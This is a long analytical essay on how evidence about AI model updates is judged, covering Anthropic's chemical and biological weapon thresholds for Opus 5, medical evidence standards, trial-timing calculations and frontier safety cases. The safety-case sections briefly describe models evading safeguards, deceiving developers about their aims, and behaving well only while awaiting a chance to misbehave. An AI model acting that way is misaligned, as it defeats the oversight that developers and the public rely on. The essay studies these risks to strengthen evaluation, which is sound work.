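Anthropic relied heavily on bridging when it assessed whether Opus 5 could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The company has two thresholds for this. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known types of these weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

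A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With such a model, a well-funded team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 and concluded that it had not reached CB-2. It ran automated tests but no uplift trials or expert red teaming for these weapons, reasoning that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Mythos 5.

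The automated tests gave only limited support for that reason:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 (human experts averaged 0.221) |
| Analysing and designing RNA sequences | Opus 5 did slightly better overall |
| The same task, with graded earlier attempts to learn from | Mythos 5 did slightly better on all measures but one |
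| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in every condition |

The main evidence on the other side came from three runs of a protein-design project. In each run, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the project and design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it gave up on distinguishing between the two muscle-regulating proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered nothing. Anthropic attributes the failures to the snapshot's habit of getting stuck in endless checks of its own work.

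Three runs are very few. If the two models were equally able and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. The runs also tested an early version of Opus 5, not the one Anthropic released. Anthropic was more cautious with the automated tests, for which it took the highest score from several snapshots, than with these runs, which made Opus 5 look safer.

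The type of failure matters too. CB-2 concerns what a well-funded team could do with the model, but in these runs the model worked alone. Someone on such a team would probably notice that it had been silent for hours and tell it to stop checking and move on. An uplift trial would measure how much that helps, but Anthropic left uplift trials out.

Anthropic has good arguments on its side. Getting stuck on a long, open-ended project is a real weakness, and developing a new weapon would be such a project. The company also notes that short automated tests designed to draw out a model's best performance can miss what matters in real laboratories. But it adds that even experienced researchers struggle to get the best scientific work out of these models. If so, the failed runs may also underestimate what Opus 5 can do.

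Leaving out uplift trials was easier to justify for CB-1 than for CB-2, where a bad result could have changed the decision. Anthropic was already treating Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applying the matching protections, so a CB-1 trial that found a large effect probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

More runs would have been a cheap improvement. If four runs of Mythos 5 had all succeeded and four of the final Opus 5 had all failed, the probability of getting that split by chance would be 1 in 70. The eight runs would have cost up to $80,000 and could have been done on the same day.

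Anthropic's cybersecurity evidence is an example of a stronger comparison. The benchmark covered 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and each model made five attempts at each one in two different set-ups. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, Mythos 5 produced 132, and Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, produced two. These results support the claim that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at attacking software, but they also show that it is far closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8.

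In biology, the evidence better supports the claim that Opus 5 is about as capable as Mythos 5 than the claim that it is less capable. Similar capability may be enough for the deployment decision if Mythos 5 is safely below the CB-2 threshold. If Mythos 5 is close to the threshold, a small error in the comparison could hide that Opus 5 is above it.

Models with similar capabilities can pose different risks. Opus 5 has roughly the same abilities as Mythos 5, but Opus 5 went on general release, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. For Opus 5, Anthropic used the same level of biological safeguards as for Opus 4.8, a less capable model that was also on general release. The safety claim for Opus 5 therefore depends on those safeguards being strong enough for a more capable model, which comparing its capabilities with those of Mythos 5 can't show.

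The EU rule would be hard to apply to biology with Mythos 5 as the reference model. Opus 5 scored higher on several relevant tests, so Anthropic would have to argue that the gains were within a negligible margin of error or too minor to increase the risk. That might be true of a difference between 0.56 and 0.59, but the argument would again depend on human judgement about what the scores mean, in a case where the code no longer required outside evaluators.

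### System cards and risk reports

Each Anthropic system card explains how the new model changes the company's latest overall risk assessment. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports regularly, though not with every release. These reports cover all of its models at once and examine the dangers and protections in more depth.

The division saves a lot of repetition. If ten models share the same monitoring system, Anthropic can describe it once. It can also consider how the models and protections work together, which is hard to do in a document about one model.

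But readers may have to follow a chain of documents to find the evidence for a claim. To assess the risk that Opus 5 might act against its developers' intentions, the system card compares it with Fable 5. The Fable 5 assessment updated an earlier one of Mythos Preview, the model from April. Each comparison may be reasonable, but someone who doubts the conclusion has to check all three assessments, and any error in the first may affect the other two.

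An old system card can also become misleading when the overall assessment changes. A hospital that read only the Opus 5 card would not know that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk the following month.

The EU code handles this better in one respect. Developers have to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case that a model's risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if one occurs. They also have to outline how they expect their models to change over the next six months. Anthropic could add something similar to its public system cards by naming the reference model behind each claim and listing the findings that would invalidate the comparison. If Mythos 5 later turned out to be more dangerous than Anthropic had thought, readers could see which other models needed reassessment.

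## How much evidence to require before release and how much after

Even if a developer can test a new version quickly, someone has to decide how much evidence to require before release and how much can come later. One approach is to require more evidence when more is at stake. Britain's health service has had standards like this for digital products since 2018.

### NICE's evidence standards

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) sorts products into three tiers by the risk they pose to patients and to the health service. The highest tier, C, has four groups.

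| Tier | Example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A: saves money or staff time | Staff scheduling that doesn't affect care | A successful pilot |
| B: helps people communicate, keep records or live healthily | A mood diary | A successful pilot |
| C: informs later decisions | Blood pressure records for a doctor to review | Also an evaluation in real use or a study of accuracy |
| C: guides the next test or treatment | Software that helps a doctor spot an irregular heartbeat | Also at least one high-quality study, which can be observational |
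| C: diagnoses | Scan analysis for treating acute stroke | Also at least one high-quality study, for example of accuracy |
| C: treats | An app that detects interrupted breathing and wakes the sleeper | Also at least one high-quality experiment or quasi-experiment, preferably a randomized trial |

Of NICE's 21 standards, 17 apply to tier A and up to 20 to tier B. The remaining standard, which requires evidence of effectiveness, applies only to tier C. For the lower tiers, a statement from a pilot site that the product worked as expected may be enough. Within tier C, NICE accepts less uncertainty if a late or wrong answer could lead to death or lasting disability. It also asks for a cost-effectiveness analysis if the product would take up a large share of the buyer's budget.

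The tier depends on the product's purpose, not on the model inside it. A hospital could use one language model to schedule porters (tier A), give general advice on sleep (tier B) and suggest diagnoses (tier C). Grading by purpose saves effort on low-risk uses, but a patient may ask the sleep adviser about chest pain. NICE wants the stated purpose to reflect how people are likely to use the product, which is hard to predict for a general chatbot. If a new function moves the product to a different group, the buyer should evaluate it again.

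NICE expects the supporting studies to test the product itself. A company that relies on studies of a similar product has to explain why they apply. For products in any tier that will change, the company and the buyer should agree how often updates will come, how they will detect a fall in performance, and whom the company will tell. But NICE sets no pass mark for an updated version, and the framework is voluntary.

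NICE last revised its evidence standards in August 2022. It expects the next revision to follow changes in how Britain regulates software and AI as medical devices. According to VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026), NICE and the health department will develop separate standards for social care.

Regulatory clearance requires less evidence than NICE does. The recent paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that current rules don't require prospective trials of patient outcomes.

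### When to wait for a trial

Developers can use tiers like NICE's to decide what kind of evidence to collect, but not whether to delay release while they collect it. A simple calculation helps with the second decision.

Suppose a version will be in use for *L* months and a conclusive trial takes *T* months, with *T* shorter than *L*. The version is harmful with probability *p*, and then costs *H* for each month of use. Otherwise it brings a benefit of *B* a month. If the developer releases it at once and never checks, the expected result is

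(1 − *p*)*BL* − *pHL*

If the developer waits for the trial and releases only a version that passes, the expected result is

(1 − *p*)*B*(*L* − *T*)

Waiting gives up *T* months of benefit from a good version and avoids *L* months of harm from a bad one. It is better when

*pH* / ((1 − *p*)*B*) > *T* / *L*

Suppose a model version has a 10% chance of being harmful and will be replaced after six months. Waiting for a three-month trial before release is justified only if the monthly harm from a harmful version would be more than 4.5 times the monthly benefit from a good one.

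If monitoring would reveal the harm and lead to withdrawal after *m* months, then *m* replaces *L*, because the harm would last only *m* months. If *m* is one month, the harm must exceed 27 times the benefit.

| Situation, with *p* = 0.1 and *T* = 3 | Waiting is better if harm exceeds benefit by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Version in use for 12 months, no monitoring | 2.25 |
| Version in use for 6 months, no monitoring | 4.5 |
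| Harm stops after 3 months | 9 |
| Harm stops after 1 month | 27 |

The right value of *L* depends on who is deciding. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 after ten weeks, so a three-month trial would end too late for someone who always uses the newest model. That person must either use the model untested or refuse it, and refusing is better if the harm is more than nine times the benefit. A hospital that kept Opus 4.6 until its earliest retirement date would have used it for a year, which makes a three-month wait much easier to justify.

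*B* and *H* should also be measured against whatever people would use otherwise. If they would use last month's model, then while the new one is delayed they miss only the improvement between the two, which may be small.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some harm continues after withdrawal. Suppose a harmful version also causes a permanent loss worth *K* as soon as it is released. Waiting is then better when *p*(*Hm* + *K*) exceeds (1 − *p*)*BT*. With the same 10% chance and three-month trial, a permanent loss worth more than 27 months of benefit justifies waiting even if monitoring stops all other harm immediately.

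Publishing a model's weights raises a similar problem. If people kept misusing a downloaded model for two years, a three-month wait would be justified even if the harm were only about 1.1 times the benefit.

Real trials also make mistakes. If a trial catches a harmful version with probability *s* and wrongly rejects a good one with probability *f*, waiting is better when

*pH*[*L* − (1 − *s*)(*L* − *T*)] > (1 − *p*)*B*[*L* − (1 − *f*)(*L* − *T*)]

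For a trial that catches 80% of harmful versions and rejects 5% of good ones, the factor rises only from 4.5 to 5.25. But a trial may reject 5% of versions whether or not they are harmful, for example when the harm is too rare for it to detect, and the factor is then nine. Waiting for such a trial is never the best choice, because the developer does better to release immediately below a factor of nine and not to release at all above it.

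A trial's findings can also apply to later versions, which strengthens the case for waiting. If two successive six-month versions share a fault and one trial would reveal it in both, the trial prevents up to 12 months of harm for a single three-month delay, and the factor falls to 2.25. How often faults carry over has to be measured, and the rate will differ between a change of instructions and a new model.

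*p* is the hardest number to set. If the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%, the factor for a six-month version rises from 4.5 to 49.5. A developer that chooses *p* for its own model has an interest in a low figure, and it may earn most of *B* while other people suffer most of *H*. Someone else should set both *p* and how *B* and *H* are weighed, or at least publish the range of values for which the decision would stay the same.

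### The half-life of truth

Health economists face a similar problem when they decide whether a trial is worth paying for. They estimate how much its results would improve each decision and multiply by the number of patients affected. That number depends on how long the decision will remain relevant. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, found that analysts usually pick a seemingly arbitrary time horizon. They argue that the horizon is a proxy for future changes in technologies, prices and evidence. The lifetime *L* is a similar proxy.

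Philips and colleagues built a simplified model that includes those changes. In it, better information about a decision can become more or less valuable over time, but information about the particular things current research can measure tends to become less valuable. This suggests that deciding whether schools should use AI tutors could become more important as more pupils use them, even as a trial of one 2026 model becomes less useful.

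The results of a long trial can lose much of their value before they are published. If a result about one model lost half its value every six months (an invented rate), an 18-month trial would have an eighth of its value left on publication, while a three-month trial would have 71%. Research on questions that outlast a model, such as whether pupils learn less when hints come too soon, would keep its value for longer.

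Modelling future change explicitly is difficult, as Philips and colleagues acknowledge. AI developers could make it easier by publishing when they expect to release and retire models, so that researchers would not have to guess how long their results will stay relevant.

### Releasing while a trial runs

A developer doesn't have to choose between waiting for a trial and doing without one. It can release the model provisionally, run the trial at the same time and withdraw the model if the trial finds harm. Suppose the monthly harm would be six times the benefit, with the same 10% chance, three-month trial and six-month version:

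| Decision | Expected result, in months of benefit |
|---|---|
| Release and never check | 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 × 6 = 1.8 |
| Wait for the trial | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Release while the trial runs | 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 × 3 = 3.6 |

Provisional release is best here, but only if companies keep their promises to finish the trial and act on the results. If the chance of that is below 50%, waiting is better.

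Several health systems already accept less evidence before release on the condition that more is gathered afterward. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate outcome, and the company must then confirm the benefit. Germany lists some health apps provisionally, and public insurers pay for them while the makers gather evidence. Medicare, America's public insurance for older people, pays for certain treatments only if the patients join a study. All three are stricter than the lowest ESSA tier for school products, which sets no deadline for the promised research.

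NICE has its own version for health technology, called early use. Under NICE (2025), a committee can recommend a product for NHS use if it could plausibly meet a need and offer value for money, and if the risks are manageable. The committee lists the uncertainties that matter most, and the company normally has three years to resolve them, largely at its own expense. NICE checks after six months that the work has begun, after a year that it is progressing, and annually after that. It can withdraw its recommendation if the company stops collecting evidence or if the evidence won't answer the essential questions.

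Under the rules, NICE also wants greater confidence that a product is worth the money if early use would involve large costs that the NHS couldn't recover. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, point out that these costs include training staff and connecting the product to existing computer systems, and that removing it may add further costs. Their group at the University of Exeter carries out these assessments for NICE.

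### What happened to the provisional approvals

NICE has often recommended products before anyone had shown that they worked better than existing care. By May 2025 it had published 21 early assessments, and in 19 of them it recommended use while companies gathered more evidence. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, a count by NICE staff (Harmala, Unwin and colleagues), reports that 28 of NICE's 33 evaluations of digital technology had gone through the early route by 2026. In 15 evaluations, evidence of effectiveness was among the essential gaps, either because nobody had compared the product with standard care or because the studies were too short.

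Heptinstall, Wakhungu and Adkins, in *Adoption and Evidence Generation in NICE Early Value Assessments (EVA) for Medtech*, found that nearly 40% of technologies had later changes to their status, and that 18% ended in withdrawal. They don't give the reasons. NICE may withdraw a recommendation because a product is unsafe, or because the company has stopped selling it or stopped answering messages, so the 18% doesn't measure how often studies failed.

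These figures also don't show how many companies delivered good evidence. Most had three years, so even the earliest recommendations, from 2023, had deadlines in 2026. Lovell and colleagues say that the agreements set no quality standards for the data, and that a company with poor data faces no clear penalty beyond a higher risk of rejection at the end. They fear a repeat of the problems with drugs, where companies widely failed to meet agreed data requests and the data often left the main uncertainties unresolved.

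Funding is also limited. When Lovell and colleagues wrote, one round of public funding had supported seven research projects, and nobody had confirmed a second round.

The proposed study designs are often weak. Heptinstall and colleagues report that NICE commonly suggested comparing patients before and after a product's introduction, or following two non-randomised groups. Under GRADE, evidence from such studies would usually start at low certainty. A company could spend three years doing everything NICE asked and still leave real doubt about whether its product works.

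Three years is also far too long for many AI products. McCarty (2026) reported in January 2026, in *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*, that the apps' makers had three years to persuade NICE. Anthropic released a new Opus model every eight weeks on average between February and September 2026. At that pace, a company that always used the newest one would go through about 19 models in three years. NICE requires companies to report significant changes that affect the research, but it would still be hard to say which product the final evidence was about.

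Provisional approval for AI should therefore have a much shorter deadline and lapse automatically if the results have not arrived by then. The company should have the study funded and ready to enrol people before release. American drug law has moved in this direction. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. These conditions would delay some releases by a few weeks, but they would make the study much more likely to be finished.

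### Deciding in advance what should trigger action

Provisional release also needs a rule for what to do if something goes wrong before the study ends. Fosset and colleagues, whose sepsis example appeared earlier, have written such a rule for software that predicts medical risks. They separate three activities that people often confuse. Performance monitoring checks the software, for example whether its risk scores are still accurate. Clinical impact monitoring follows patients' outcomes. A trial or a careful causal analysis tests whether the software changed those outcomes.

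Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. Software can remain accurate but stop helping because doctors have started to ignore its alerts. It can also become less accurate without harming anyone, because doctors recognise and override the bad predictions.

In Fosset and colleagues' protocol, a hospital team sets limits before deployment. The team includes a clinician, an engineer, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient or community representative. It sorts each warning into one of four types: worse patient outcomes, worse software performance, unfairness to a group, or a change in circumstances. If a warning stays within the limits, monitoring continues. Otherwise, the team pauses the software for the affected patients or goes back to an earlier version, and looks for the cause.

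The next step depends on what the team needs to know:

| What the team needs to know | What it does |
|---|---|
| Did staff follow the monitoring and update rules? | Audits the process |
| Has a correction restored accuracy, and do patients still benefit? | Runs a trial that measures both, for example by introducing the corrected software at different sites in random order |
| Does the software still help patients at all? | Keeps the software paused and runs a full trial |

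A change in how doctors define a disease could lead to the full trial. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, so software trained on the old definition was predicting something doctors no longer called sepsis.

Fosset and colleagues leave each hospital to set its own numerical limits, which is hard to do. Suppose sepsis software normally catches 85% of cases, and a hospital will pause it in any month when it catches fewer than 75%. The table compares the rule for all patients with the same rule for patients aged 70 and over.

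| | All patients, 100 cases a month | Aged 70 and over, 20 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | 3.5% | 57% |
| Chance of detecting a fall to 70% in the first month | 84% | 58% |

For the whole hospital, the rule works well, and the detection time *m* in the waiting calculation would be little more than a month. For older patients, the rule would probably cause at least one needless pause a year and would still miss a serious drop in performance in the first month about four times in ten. Combining several months of data for older patients would reduce false alarms but lengthen *m*. Both columns assume that the hospital soon finds out who really had sepsis. For outcomes that take years to appear, *m* could be longer than the time the version is in use.

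Language models are harder to monitor this way because a free-text answer can contain kinds of errors that nobody has thought to count. But if the supplier announces that it is replacing the model, a hospital could treat the announcement alone as a trigger to test the new model on saved cases before any doctor sees its answers.

Anthropic did not suspend Fable 5 in June because of a limit set in advance. Without Amazon's report, the model would probably have stayed on sale whether or not the safeguards worked.

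### Whether American law already requires evaluation

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that federal agencies already have the legal authority, and often the duty, to keep evaluating their AI systems after deployment. It also shows how easily buyers can sign away their right to check what they buy. An American law school nearly signed an AI product licence that banned the school from any "test or review" of the system. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

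This approach is based on three bodies of law, none written for AI. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure progress and explain failures. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to publish the questions they need to answer and plan studies to answer them. Procurement rules let agencies test prototypes before buying and require suppliers to keep evidence that their products meet the agreed standard.

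Ho and colleagues combine these into three levels of rigour. Agencies would report performance measures every year for all AI projects. They would add continuous quality checks through their contracts, with suppliers doing much of the work. For the most important projects, they would run pilots or randomized trials. Like NICE's tiers, this reserves the most expensive research for the projects with the highest stakes, but even the lowest level continues after deployment.

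A trial in Colorado shows the value of the top level of evidence. Officials handling unemployment benefits tested a generative AI assistant and found that it did not save time compared with a control group. Monitoring and user surveys alone would have made it look like a success, because results looked better than in earlier periods and reviewers liked it.

Agencies have made little use of these powers for AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. The department's system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo exceeded every performance target in one official report, though none of those targets measured accuracy or false positives.

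The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. A central government unit that had completed over 120 evaluations since 2015 no longer exists.

Agencies under pressure can also relax their targets. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023 but took 218, and its target for 2025 was 215. An agency that sets its own limits for an AI system could relax them too, which is a good reason to have someone else approve any change.

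Newer, more specific White House guidance requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and protect independent evaluation in their contracts. But a later administration can cancel the guidance without asking Congress. Ho and colleagues want Congress or the White House budget office to declare that contract terms forbidding testing are unenforceable when an AI system affects rights or safety.

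They make a convincing case that agencies have the authority to evaluate AI, but the record suggests that staff, money and independence are scarcer, as they emphasise. Their argument mainly concerns the government as a buyer and user of AI. It gives an agency good grounds to demand new tests whenever a supplier changes the model, but it doesn't give the government power to decide whether the developer may release that model to everyone else.

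## How a frontier safety case uses evidence

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer may have benchmark scores, red-team reports and monitoring data from earlier models. A safety case explains why this evidence together shows that the new model is safe enough, even though no single piece does. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes a Ministry of Defence standard that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that reviewers should presume a system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

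### A small case written out

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, record or other source of trusted facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

In an invented example, a developer wants to offer a model version to the public from its own servers for six months.

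| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For six months, public access to this version will not enable unskilled people to carry out serious cyberattacks |
| First supporting claim | The version can't do the difficult parts of such an attack |
| Evidence | It solved 10% of a set of test tasks, even after extra training on similar ones. Experts had put the danger level at 40% |
| Second supporting claim | Users won't be able to add the missing ability within six months |
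| Evidence | New prompts and supporting software have never raised an earlier version's score by more than 15 points in six months |
| Assumption | The test tasks cover every realistic way for the version to help an attacker |

The argument is that the version is well below the danger level now and will still be below it in six months, at about 25% or less.

A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, for example that a novice has already used the model in a serious attack. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as a scoring error would. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. For example, if the model can help attackers in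 some way that the tasks don't cover, its low score is accurate but doesn't support the first claim.

A safety case has to rule out every route to a harm, so overlooking a route is a more serious flaw than it would have been in the colonoscopy evidence chain, which had to establish only one route to a benefit.

The case also holds only within its stated scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that allows for a year of better prompts and supporting software, plus some further training, and requires a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. Their sketch defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Showing by observation alone that a system meets this standard would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so nearly all the support has to come from the argument.

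### From nuclear plants to AI

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that products were safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases made companies responsible for examining it, and the cases have since spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare and self-driving cars.

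There is little evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, while critics think they give false assurance, and that few empirical studies exist. Disasters are rare, so it would be hard to show that safety cases had prevented any.

### Arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a frontier developer can make by the reason the model won't cause a catastrophe.

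| Argument | Evidence it needs | How a new version can invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards | It fails tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, even after training on them | It passes the tasks |
| Control: the model might cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it | Skilled testers fail to get past the safeguards | It is better at evading them, or does more damage when they fail |
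| Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves well in a wide variety of situations, and there is good reason to expect this to continue | Its training has changed how it behaves |

They expect developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models become more capable. Developers might eventually need a fourth argument, deference, in which AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for other systems.

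Inability arguments are the most likely to be invalidated by a new version, because developers usually try to make each version more capable. By Opus 5, for example, Anthropic was relying on safeguards, not inability, for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Inability arguments are also the easiest to recheck, since a developer can rerun automated tasks on every version. It is harder to show that the testers are as resourceful as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers will find the best supporting software for any given task, so the developer must argue that they came close enough.

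Some control evidence can carry over between model versions, because they may share safeguards. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 could also screen requests to a later model. But even if it blocked the same share of attacks, a more capable model could give more dangerous answers to the requests that got through.

Evidence of trustworthiness is the hardest to replace after an update. Tests can miss rare misbehaviour that would still occur often across a billion conversations, and users may try harder than testers to provoke it. Clymer and colleagues also worry that a model might behave well only while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. In 2024, they thought ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

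They also rated 16 specific arguments on how practical each was, how much confidence it could provide and whether it would work for much more powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three criteria.

### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tested whether anyone can determine how confident to be in a safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to part of a published template for cyber misuse. Reviewers first check that the reasoning is sound, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and try to resolve them, and finally decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They assign probabilities only to cases whose reasoning passes the first check.

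These probabilities measure how well the case supports its claim, not the chance of harm. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in the forecast.

Their example is a claim that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The probabilities are invented:

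| Part of the argument | Probability given the evidence | Probability that the evidence is a sound basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The company takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh probability, 0.8, is for the assumption that each step follows the last without delay.

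Multiplying all seven probabilities, as for the lesson planner, gives about 0.17. The other method subtracts the sum of the doubts (0.4, 0.2 and so on) from 1. Here the doubts total 1.5, so the result is negative and counts as zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3%, and these parts are only a fragment of a full case.

Only multiplication requires the parts to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume this. Subtracting the doubts gives a minimum that holds however the parts are related, but for any long argument that minimum is likely to be zero.

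Adding arguments to a case can also raise confidence, if they separately support the same claim. If an inability argument and a control argument each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. The errors may be related, though, for example if the same testers overlooked the same kind of attack in both.

### Where the probabilities come from

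Some probabilities have to be predicted, such as the chance that executives would really shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues tried using AI to estimate these. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts in 40 roles, give estimates, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 already resolved forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than forecasts on the Metaculus website.

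The panel then estimated how likely each of eight doubts in the cyber template was to be true. It put the chance that developers would lack the incentive to shut a model down at 67%, for example, and repeated runs varied by about 6 points. These repeatable answers could still be wrong, because the panel consists of 50 copies of one model, which are likely to share its mistakes. The panel may also have hardly distinguished between the doubts, since seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73% even though the doubts were quite different.

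Experts still decide which claims are needed, how strong the evidence must be, and whether to adjust or override a calculated result. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the final number fairly meaningless on its own and recommend using it to compare arguments.

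It can be useful for that purpose. In the seven-day example, resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the doubt about whether managers would follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 0.20. The company should probably work on detection first, even if all the inputs are rough, though Barrett and colleagues would also consider how much work resolving each doubt would take.

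### How this differs from a GRADE rating

A GRADE rating covers one outcome and one body of studies. A safety case may combine several bodies of evidence with engineering records and expert opinion, so confidence in it also depends on the reasoning that joins them. In the small case above, the top claim could be false even if reviewers found no fault with the test results, because the tasks might have left out a kind of attack. GRADE can treat a poor match between the tasks and real attacks as indirectness, but none of its five criteria covers whether a list of possible harms is complete.

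Unlike a GRADE rating, a claim that a model is "safe enough" depends on judging both how likely the harm is and how much risk people should accept. Buhl and colleagues make the second judgement explicit by stating a numerical limit in the top claim.

One advantage of GRADE is its common criteria for evidence. Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a threshold for how strong evidence must be, so two developers could make the same claim on very different evidence. Developers could borrow from GRADE by rating the evidence for each supporting claim before they build the argument.

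### The criticism that safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems, argue that frontier developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early in design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly serve to justify releasing a finished model. The researchers contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design process. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of an engine's safety case.

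They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision already made. Their own sketch covers two dangers: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they want evidence from development, release and the period afterwards. A developer might show, for example, that it filtered dangerous material from the training data, then that its safeguards worked, and then that monitoring continued.

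The criticism is partly fair. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, but they also want auditors to keep checking each case and to revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it. Buhl and colleagues mention that in some fields people write a safety case before they develop a system and update it throughout the system's life.

The comparison with aircraft has limits too. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Design records are therefore weaker evidence in an AI safety case than in one for an engine, and more of the evidence has to come from tests of the finished model.

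Evidence from development is still useful. If a model scores badly on weapons-related tasks, a record of filtered training data makes it more plausible that the model lacks the knowledge rather than hiding it. Evidence about how a company makes decisions may also stay valid longer than evidence about any one model. For instance, a record of managers delaying releases after bad test results would also be relevant to the next version.

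### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Another objection, from Greenblatt (2025) in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. They are under more pressure to do this if the company would release the model anyway, because the safety case then serves mainly to make the company look good.

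Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports, which would collect all the important evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks that the company can't rule out. It wouldn't have to conclude how high the risk is. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review it and comment publicly on whether the company had removed anything important.

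Greenblatt also considers an objection to this plan. When evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, a risk report may find no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to prove safety, but expects them to produce bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. As a compromise, a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for reviewers to criticise, and say openly when it can no longer make a good one.

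Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is really criticising safety cases written at the end of development, and that a proper safety case should use evidence about risk collected throughout. That would help, but a company that wants to release its model could still collect the evidence selectively.

Another answer is to let developers argue for safety and appoint someone else to argue against them. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial. They want some of the challengers to come from outside the company. Clymer and colleagues suggest a formal "risk case" to set against the safety case, although Feakins and colleagues say Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

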